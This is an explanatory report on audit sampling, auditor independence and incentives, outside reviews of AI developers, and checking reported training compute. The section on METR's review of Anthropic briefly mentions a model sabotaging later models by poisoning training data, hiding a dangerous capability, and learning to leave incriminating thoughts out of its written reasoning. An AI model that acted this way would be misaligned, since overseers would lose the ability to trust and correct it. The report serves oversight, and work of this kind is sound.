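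A larger sample doesn't help auditors find errors that leave no trace in the records. Auditors may also reject correct records by mistake. If an auditor wrongly rejects 1% of correct records, a flawless set of 299 has a 95% chance of producing at least one apparent error, so someone should recheck each apparent error before the auditor reports it.

According to *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, auditors often enlarge the sample as a safety margin because they know inspections can go wrong, and clients then press them to give up the margin to save money.

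### Choosing a design

A simple random sample gives every record the same chance of selection. It is the right choice when the auditor knows little about where errors are likely to be, and the formulas above apply to it directly. She needs a numbered list and a random process fixed in advance, because people who pick "at random" by eye tend to have biases they don't notice. Taking every seventh day's page from a random starting day is easier, but all the pages will then come from the same day of the week.

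An auditor who knows that some records are more likely to be wrong can divide the list into strata and sample from each. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 records from day shifts, of which 9 are wrong, and 1,000 from night shifts, of which 50 are wrong. A random sample of 200 from the whole list has about a 70% chance of including an error. If she takes 100 from each shift, the chance is over 99%. But about 2.6% of the records in that sample will be wrong, compared with 0.59% of the whole list. To estimate the overall rate, she has to weight each stratum by its size. WHO recommends such weights for surveys of clinics, calculated separately for each type of event because the number of events differs.

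If an auditor samples the same share of every stratum, the way a dishonest manager divides false records among the strata makes little difference to her chance of catching him. Suppose she checks 25.9% of day records and 25.9% of night records, and he puts five false records in each. Her chance of finding at least one is only 78% in each stratum, but her chance of missing all ten is 0.224 × 0.224 = 5%, the same as if he had put them all in one. The IAEA's manual shows this with seven types of nuclear material and three ways of dividing a theft among them, and the chance of missing the theft is between 4.3% and 4.9% in each case.

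When records are spread over many sites, the auditor can travel less by using a cluster sample, which means choosing a few clinics and reading several records at each. Records from one clinic tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number from different clinics. To correct for this, the auditor usually multiplies the required number of records by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per clinic and ρ measures how similar records within a clinic are, from 0 (no more similar than records from different clinics) to 1 (identical). With 20 records per clinic and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so a requirement of 299 records grows to about 583, and the auditor has to visit 30 clinics instead of 15.

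The design effect is a rough guide for rare errors because they may all be in one place. Suppose 100 clinics have 100 records each, and all 100 wrong records are in a single clinic. An auditor who reads every record in 15 randomly chosen clinics has a 15% chance of finding an error. A random sample of 299 records from all the clinics would give her a 95% chance, but she might have to visit nearly every clinic to read them. IPPC describes a more accurate formula for clustered errors, but it requires knowing how clustered they are, and inspectors generally don't know that.

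An auditor who only needs to find errors, not estimate their rate, can choose the records that seem most suspicious. IPPC accepts such targeted samples for finding pests, but not for drawing conclusions about the whole shipment. It also forbids inspectors from repeating a properly drawn sample in the hope of a different result.

### Passing or failing a site

An auditor with many sites may only need to know which ones require a full review. In lot quality assurance sampling, first used to accept or reject batches of factory goods, the auditor checks a fixed number of records at each site and fails the site if the errors exceed a set maximum. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues tested the method in Malawi by checking 76 records per clinic and failing any clinic where seven or more had discrepancies. They chose these numbers so that a clinic with 5% errors would have at most a 10% chance of failing,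 and one with 15% errors at most a 5% chance of passing. A clinic with 10% errors would pass about 35% of the time.

The supervisors had also checked every record at the 19 clinics, so the correct classification was known. All 16 clinics with no more than 5% errors passed, and the one with more than 15% failed. Reviewing only the clinics that failed would have reduced the time spent on records from 28.5 hours to about 8, but it would not have made the totals more accurate. The uncorrected registers undercounted patients who had abandoned treatment by 5.6%, and after corrections at the failing clinics the undercount was 5.8%. A stricter limit of three discrepancies reduced it to 2.8% but took over 13 hours. This design is good for deciding where to send supervisors, but an auditor who has to correct a national figure needs an estimate, which usually takes a larger sample.

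The usual calculation also depends on a simple random sample. Bilukha and Blanton (2008), in *Interpreting results of cluster surveys in emergency settings*, criticise a version for cluster surveys of malnutrition because it tends to raise false alarms. They prefer to report the probability that the malnutrition rate exceeds the limit and let decision-makers weigh it, which seems sensible when failing a site has serious consequences.

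### Records of unequal size

Some records matter far more than others. Here is an invented ledger of computing jobs at an AI developer, measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour):

| Type of job | Number of jobs | Chip-hours per job | Share of all chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 10 | 730,000 | 73% |
| Medium runs | 90 | 20,000 | 18% |
| Small experiments | 900 | 1,000 | 9% |
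| All jobs | 1,000 | 10,000 on average | 100% |

A random sample of 50 jobs has a 60% chance of including none of the large runs. The IAEA's formula also gives far too small a sample here. If the auditor wants to detect false entries worth 730,000 chip-hours, dividing by the average job size gives d = 73, and the formula gives a sample of 41. But one large run can hide that much, and a sample of 41 jobs out of 1,000 has a 4.1% chance of including it, not the intended 95%. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that the formula is for items of equal weight and that real items generally differ to some extent.

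Sampling in proportion to size solves this problem. The auditor lays the jobs end to end on a line of 10 million chip-hours, picks a random starting point within the first 200,000, and selects the job at that point and at every 200,000 chip-hours after it, for 50 points in all. The sample always includes all ten large runs, because each is longer than the interval. The other points fall on about nine medium runs and four or five small experiments. The auditor therefore checks only about 24 jobs, which account for about 75% of the chip-hours.

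This works well for finding overstatement, because a job with an inflated entry is more likely to be selected. It works badly for understatement. If a developer enters a large run as 1,000 chip-hours, its chance of selection is 0.5%, compared with 5% in a simple random sample of 50 jobs, and a run missing from the ledger can't be selected. An auditor who suspects understatement should measure size by something the developer didn't enter by hand, such as electricity use, or do compute accounting (checking that all declared uses of the chips add up to what the chips could have done).

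The usual margin of error is also unreliable when records are unequal and few contain errors. A National Academies text on auditing accounts notes that if a sample contains no errors, the estimated standard deviation of the total error is zero. This would imply that the auditor knows the total exactly after checking only a few dozen entries.

### Rare events and automated screening

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how common ordinary errors are, but a very poor way to find rare ones. Suppose an AI developer has stored a million transcripts, 20 of which contain a serious incident. A random sample of 299 has a 0.6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 139,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that is more than six years' work for one person, and on average they would find about three of the 20.

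Software can instead screen every transcript and flag those that look suspicious for people to read. Suppose it flags 2,000 and the reviewers confirm 16 incidents. Reporting 16 as the total would leave out any incidents the software missed, and the developer cannot estimate that number from the flagged transcripts alone. EDRM (2015), a guide to reviewing documents for lawsuits, calls this kind of selection a judgmental sample and notes that either a person or a machine can draw one.

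The miss rate is the share of real incidents that the screen failed to flag. To estimate it, reviewers have to read some of the 998,000 transcripts the screen didn't flag. If they read 3,000 of these at random and find no incident, the Rule of Three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of unflagged transcripts that contain one. The screen could therefore have missed almost 1,000 incidents. It found 16, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. To rule out 16 or more missed incidents, reviewers would have to read about 170,000 unflagged transcripts without finding an incident.

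Stratifying the unflagged transcripts helps if the software gives each one a score. Suppose 20,000 scored just below the level for a flag, and reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and find one incident. They would estimate roughly ten missed incidents in that group. This is useful to know and takes a manageable amount of reading, and the developer can then lower the threshold and read the rest of the group. But reviewers would remain almost as uncertain about the other 978,000 transcripts, which could well include an incident of a kind that nobody thought of when designing the screen.

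Another method is to plant known incidents and count how many the screen flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, it misses 10% of that set. Real incidents may be harder to spot, especially if the people who built the screen also wrote the test cases. Reviewers also make mistakes, so if the screen flags 80% of incidents and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the process finds 72% of all incidents.

### Estimating the total from two lists

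If two lists each contain part of the same set of events, their overlap can show roughly how many events are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a ward's register has 60 medication errors for the year and the pharmacy's log has 50, of which 30 are also in the register. The register therefore contains 60% of the errors the pharmacy knows about. If it contains the same share of all errors, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. In general the estimate is ab/m, where a and b are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of events on both. This has no value when m is zero and tends to be too high when m is small, so statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version:

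N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 61 × 51 / 31 − 1 = 99. The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 19 more are on neither list. The variance of the estimate is (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)), which is 60.7 here. The standard error is its square root, 7.8, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 84 to 115.

That interval covers only chance variation. The estimate also depends on the lists being independent, meaning that an error in the register is as likely as any other error to be in the pharmacy's log. In the table, the lists still have 60 and 50 errors, and only the overlap changes.

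| How the lists came about | Errors on both lists | Chapman estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy copied its log from the register | 50 | 60 |
| The lists are independent | 30 | 99 |
| Staff usually tell the ward or the pharmacy, but not both | 10 | 282 |

The estimate is too low if events on one list are more likely than other events to be on the second list, because the overlap is then too large, and too high if they are less likely. In safety data, the estimate is probably too low more often than too high, because obvious errors tend to be on both lists and subtle errors on neither. Suppose there are 100 obvious and 100 subtle errors, and each list independently includes half of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones. Each list then has 60 errors, 26 of which are on both lists, and the estimate is 137 although the true number is 200.

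The auditor can reduce this bias by estimating obvious and subtle errors separately, but the overlap for subtle errors would be a single case, far too few for an estimate. A third list would let her test whether pairs of lists are related, but it would not reveal errors missing from all three, such as an overdose that nobody noticed. Two automated screens that search the same transcripts for similar words are also likely to miss the same cases, so close agreement between them is weak evidence that they have found everything.

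She also has to match the lists correctly. If the ward and the pharmacy wrote down different times for five of the 30 shared errors and she fails to match them, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises from 99 to 119.

### Records outside the sampling frame

An audit's results apply only to its sampling frame, the list of records from which it draws the sample. Suppose the frame contains 80% of a hospital's records and a random sample of 299 contains no errors. The auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the records in the frame are wrong. If she has no information about the other 20%, the error rate for the whole hospital could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%. Checking 3,000 records and finding no errors would lower that limit only to about 20.1%.

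For surveys of clinics, WHO requires a master list of facilities as the sampling frame. It then adjusts the results for clinics whose registers or reports the auditors couldn't find, assuming these records are missing at random. If the clinics that lost their registers are also the ones that exaggerated, the adjustment will make their reports seem as accurate as those of the other clinics. Capture-recapture, which compares overlapping lists, can reveal gaps in a frame if one of the lists comes from outside it, but the estimate excludes events that had no chance of reaching either list.

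Records can also drop out after the auditor draws the sample. When a treatment card was missing in Malawi, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues took the next card instead. This substitution is reasonable in a study of how carefully clinics copy their data, but it would allow a clinic under suspicion to remove a bad record from the sample by losing the card. In an audit of a self-report, it is safer to keep the missing record in the sample and count it as an error until someone produces it.

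## How an auditor's selection and pay affect what an audit finds

An auditor who can't find a treatment card has to decide whether to count it as an error. If the clinic hired her and can replace her next year, she may lose it as a client by counting the error. This conflict of interest affects how she judges the evidence and sometimes whether she looks for any, so a larger sample doesn't solve the problem.

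Suppose a hospital reports 14 medication errors and the auditor it pays 10,000 a year finds 20. She expects to keep the contract for three more years if she confirms the 14, and to lose it if she reports the 20, so confirming the 14 is worth 30,000 to her. A false report could cost her a licence worth 200,000, but with a 2% chance that anyone checks her work, the expected penalty is 4,000. An auditor who thinks only about money will confirm the 14. If someone rechecks 20% of her audits, the expected penalty rises to 40,000 and she will report the 20. If an outside body assigns the auditors, the hospital can't offer her future contracts, though it could still offer her a bribe.

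Auditors who would never make this calculation may still favour their clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite earlier work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their experiment tested whether different incentives could overcome this bias.

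### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant in the study had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board recertifies audit teams every two years. No firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files a false report can lose its certification.

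Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment included all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. In 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants came under a reformed system, and the other 240 stayed under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

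- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" were unannounced and typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit.
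- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the usual system, where the auditors did not expect them, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent measurements in both groups. The first row of the table gives the share of airborne particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The second gives the share of readings for eight air and water pollutants that were within the limit, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

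| | Usual system: auditors | Usual system: backchecks | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while backchecks found that 59% did. A desk review would have shown the auditors' readings bunching just below the limit, but that would not have proved they were making up numbers. Plants might have spent just enough on filters to comply, or the board might have set a limit that most plants could barely meet. The backcheck readings did not bunch there, as they would have in either case.

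The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the backchecks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring a very clean chimney. Some invented figures therefore probably made clean plants look dirtier than they were.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest firms.

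Some plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than in the comparison group, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. Because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Those plants also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off a utility in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good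 reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment supports the package as a whole, but it can't show how much each part contributed. No group of plants had randomly assigned auditors without the central fund, or higher fees without backchecks, and the sample was too small to test each part separately.

Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year after the other reforms. Under the reformed system, the pollution that auditors reported had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began at the start of the second year. Reported pollution did not jump this way under the usual system. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but anything else that changed for these plants at the same time could also have caused the jump.

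Higher fees probably did little by themselves. Auditors under the reformed system received about 21,000 rupees per plant above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to make up figures. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

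The formula used to pay auditors for accuracy let errors in opposite directions cancel out, as the verification factor does. An auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still get a good score.

### Road projects in Indonesian villages

Plants in Gujarat already had to undergo an audit every year, but *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied what happens when an audit goes from unlikely to certain. The study covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. The average project cost about $8,900, and the central government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly selected areas containing 283 of the villages, the research team announced before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

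To find out how much money was missing, Olken estimated each road's true cost independently of the village's accounts. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about prices, and workers about wages. To correct for the material that is always lost during building, Olken had four 60-metre test roads built with known quantities and measured in the same way. He calculated missing spending as the natural logarithm of the reported cost minus the natural logarithm of the estimated cost. If a village reported $9,000 and the estimate was $7,000, missing spending would be ln(9,000/7,000) = 0.25, or roughly 25%.

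In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. With smaller works such as culverts included, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9%. Olken puts the overall effect at about eight percentage points. It may be smaller, since one version of the analysis gave 4.8 points for the roads alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all the missing money came from villages claiming more rock and labour than they had used. They reported prices close to the market rate, which anyone could check.

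The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' advice. Villages the auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

Some officials who expected an audit may have switched from billing for nonexistent gravel to giving relatives jobs. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who was hired. Overall, 30% of households in the survey had someone in paid work on the road. In the villages that expected an audit, the figure was about 8 percentage points higher for relatives of village officials than for such relatives elsewhere, and about 14 points higher for relatives of the project's head. Officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work before an inspection. But Olken found no similar increase for villagers with many social ties, who should have been reliable too, and relatives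 were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He leans towards favouritism but doesn't consider the question settled.

Similarly, if a hospital's auditors count only errors that reached a patient, staff may start to classify doubtful cases as errors caught in time. Auditors should therefore also check related categories, such as errors caught in time.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly a breach of procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts, and seldom proof of theft. The threat of an audit reduced missing spending most where the village head faced an election within two years, to about 6%, Olken estimates.

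### Designing the auditor's job

It is safest for someone with no stake in the result to assign the auditors. Random assignment for a single year worked for audits of chimney emissions, but Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's books. An AI developer's job logs are probably at least as hard to learn, so an assignment of several years makes sense, provided the developer has no say in whether it continues.

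Audited organisations can pay for the audits as long as the money passes through a common fund and none of them can withhold it from a particular auditor. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. If a regulator pays for two days of work but expects a recount of five registers, the auditor probably won't finish the recount.

Rechecks don't need to be frequent. If a second auditor repeats a random 20% of readings, an auditor who has falsified five has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵), and one who has falsified ten has an 89% chance. The second auditor also needs to be independent. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who did the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors if the study had run longer than two years.

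A regulator can announce that an audit will happen without revealing its date. In the Indonesian experiment, the announcement reduced theft, and the villages didn't need to know the day. In the Gujarat experiment, plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could have run their filters only on those days, which is a reason to make visits unannounced. For incident reports, a regulator can promise to audit every report but keep the date and the choice of records secret.

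Findings also need consequences if they are to change behaviour. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution when an accurate report could get them closed, and audits worked better on village heads who would soon face an election. But heavier penalties also increase what an organisation would pay for a favourable report.

Auditors often rely on what staff tell them, so it matters who chooses the staff. Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms about the project. Where schools sent the forms home with children, missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, although the effect was borderline significant. Where neighbourhood heads linked to the village government handed out the forms, the comments were more favourable and missing spending didn't fall.

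An official audit may also discourage people from speaking up. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, found that involving villagers substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. If the same happens in companies, staff who expect an audit may leave the auditors to find problems. A regulator should keep a separate channel for staff reports and check whether the number of reports drops once audits begin.

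### Outside reviews of AI developers

Current reviews of AI developers include few of these protections. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the terms of one review in unusual detail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

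Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critical review by one of its own teams, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. METR has not published the answers, and it relied heavily on Anthropic having answered honestly. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

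In one of its first answers, Anthropic indicated, probably wrongly, that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can train a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to rely on Anthropic to investigate itself.

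Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood the purpose to be protecting confidential information. METR may well be right, but a reviewer who expects the company to read the draft and wants to be invited back has some reason to soften it. METR does not state in the review whether Anthropic paid for the work.

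*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI companies, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The audits would cover released products as well as how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AAL-1 involves limited access and resembles the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. The baseline would therefore change little for developers that already invite outside testers, but it could matter for others.

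A higher level of access doesn't make an auditor independent. A developer could show a reviewer every transcript for years and still have picked the reviewer most likely to approve. Funding can also cast doubt on an auditor's independence. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, the institute behind the proposal, had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says that these donors want more accountability, and they are giving their own money, not their employers'. An auditor with such funding should still disclose it, since the donors may own shares in the companies it audits.

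The same design questions apply to Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, the external auditors in the White House accord, and the evaluators that developers have pledged to embed in their companies. Calling an auditor "independent" in a law or pledge doesn't settle these questions. A hypothetical law that orders each developer to "retain an independent auditor" would have the same weakness as Gujarat's usual system. A hypothetical law that has a state agency assign the auditor and pay from a levy on all developers would be close to Gujarat's reformed system.

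An embedded evaluator could notice things that a visitor would never think to ask about. But she would also work beside the people she assesses, perhaps for years, and might come to see their problems as they do. Regular rotation and occasional rechecks by someone from outside the company would reduce this risk.

It may also be hard to find enough auditors with no ties to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) discusses SB 53, a California law that relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that the state needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this influenced the report. But if the same few people are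 qualified to write the rules, audit the companies and work for them, some auditors will be assessing a company they hope to join. A waiting period before an auditor may take such a job would help, but it would also make auditing less attractive.

### Voluntary and compulsory access

The main argument for voluntary access is that it may make companies more candid. Anthropic let METR read an internal critique of its report and then corrected an answer in a way that weakened its own case. A company that faced a fine for every admission might have let its lawyers answer, and they might have said only "negligible". American hospitals' safety reports are confidential for a similar reason. But the Anthropic example is only one review of one company, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have disclosed under a legal duty.

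One argument for compulsory access is that some developers invite no reviewers. A company with a serious problem has the most reason to refuse a review, or to agree to one that avoids the problem, so voluntary reviews probably make the industry look better than it is. The company can also decide whom the reviewer may talk to. METR, for example, needed permission to discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had also tested it.

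Making audits compulsory isn't enough. Gujarat's audits were compulsory from the start, and the board could close a plant or cut off its electricity for not submitting one. About 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or believed they were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the usual system were not submitting reports. The plants under that system that did submit a report had chosen their own auditors, and the table shows the results.

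Neither experiment compared voluntary with compulsory access, so the choice has to be based on what the audit is for. If a reported number can trigger a legal duty or a fine, compulsory access to the source records seems clearly better, because a developer near the limit has a reason to keep auditors out. For open-ended questions, such as whether a model could be hiding its reasoning, a reviewer needs staff to volunteer information she didn't know to ask for, and a legal order is a poor way to get it.

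A law could both compel access to logs and transcripts and protect anything further that a developer chooses to disclose. The protection would have to exclude incidents that the developer already had a duty to report. Otherwise, the developer could leave them out of its report and disclose them only when it heard that the auditor was coming.

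## Checking reported training compute

METR could not directly verify how much computing power had gone into Anthropic's models, and regulators usually cannot directly verify the compute figures that developers give them either. In one way, these figures should be easier to audit than counts of medication errors. A medication error can leave no trace, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which leaves evidence in invoices and electricity meter readings. The harder problem is that developers can count the compute for the same run in several ways, and the results can differ enough to change which laws apply.

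### What developers report

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI record their compute in a *Model Documentation Form*. They hand over parts of it only when the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, requests them. National authorities must request information through the AI Office and get less detail. In the table, parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a chip-day is one chip running for one day.

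| Item | AI Office receives | National authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude |
| Training time | days and chip-days, one significant figure | a range, such as 1–3 months |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | a range |
| Size of the training data | two significant figures | one significant figure |
| Energy used in training | two significant figures | two significant figures |
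| How the developer measured compute | description | description |

An order-of-magnitude figure for training compute is too coarse to determine whether a model exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A national authority that receives "10^25" can't tell whether the developer used 1.2 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer rounds to the nearest power of ten, the true figure could also be 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

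California's SB 53 has a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as did a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that the EU and US thresholds could make companies less willing to release models that exceed them. A developer near a threshold therefore has a reason to underreport compute, so an auditor should worry more about omissions than exaggeration.

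The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Only reports below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above 1.43 × 10^25 put the model clearly on one side of the threshold. The margin makes sense for estimates made before training is complete, which is one reason the guidelines give for it. Once the run is over, an auditor should expect a much smaller error.

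### What one number leaves out

Readers can't tell from a figure in FLOP which work the developer included. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which recommends counting all the compute a project uses, with a few exceptions. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model, and synthetic data are training material that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, generated.

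| Work | Commission's guidelines | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | counted | counted |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | counted | counted |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private | counted | counted |
| Exploratory experiments | left out | counted |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | left out | counted |
| Work lost in a crash and repeated | not mentioned | counted |
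| Safety tests | left out | left out if they serve only to reduce risks to society |

California's law expressly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but it doesn't mention experiments or synthetic data. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues would generally count only computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. That would exclude most synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text includes it.

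Some of these boundaries are hard to audit. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the guidelines require it to count the compute for all 100. But if a synthetic data experiment fails and the developer discards the results, it counts none of that compute. The job log would look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs a record of what happened to the samples.

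Erben and colleagues warn against leaving training techniques out of the compute total just because they are meant to improve safety, since these techniques often improve capabilities too. That seems right for an audit, because a category that depends on the developer's intention is easy to misuse and nearly impossible to check from a log.

These choices mattered less when most training compute went into pre-training, the long initial run on a huge collection of data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training's share at 90–99% when the EU drafted the AI Act. Later training can still use very little compute. Erben and colleagues put one preference-training step for the model Tülu 405B at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. But they also cite an estimate of roughly 20% for the later training of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained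 to reason at length, and leaving out 20% can easily bring a model's reported compute below a threshold.

The total also doesn't show the number format, because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10^25 FLOP may need only half the chip time in the 8-bit format. Developers do report chip type in the documentation form, where they list chip-days separately for each type, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. But the form has no field for the data centre, and the dates of the run appear only if the developer includes them in describing the training period. Without a site and dates, an auditor can't find the right electricity meter.

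### Two estimates of the same run

An auditor can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips, and the guidelines give a formula for each. For many large language models, the first formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. An invented model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens therefore needs 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

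The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips actually achieved. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips for 40 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and reports 40% utilisation. Forty days are 3,456,000 seconds, so the result is 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15% more than the first estimate.

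Here is one way in which both figures could be right:

| Work done by the chips | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Operations in the formula 6 × P × D | 1.20 × 10^25 |
| Recomputation | 0.12 × 10^25 |
| Work repeated after crashes | 0.06 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.38 × 10^25 |

Because chips have limited memory, they delete some intermediate results and recompute them when needed. If they repeat 30% of the prediction step, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations in the formula, they do 0.6 extra operations, or 10% more. Crashes explain the rest. After a crash, training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and the chips repeat everything since then. If training crashed once a day and lost a little over an hour each time on average, the repeated work would take up about 1.8 of the 40 days. The auditor can check this by looking for about 40 restarts in the job log.

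The two estimates also imply different utilisations. At full speed, the chips could have performed 3.46 × 10^25 operations in 40 days. All the operations they actually performed come to 40% of that, the hardware FLOP utilisation. The operations in the formula alone come to 35%, the model FLOP utilisation. If the developer had used 35% in the hardware formula, the two estimates would have matched.

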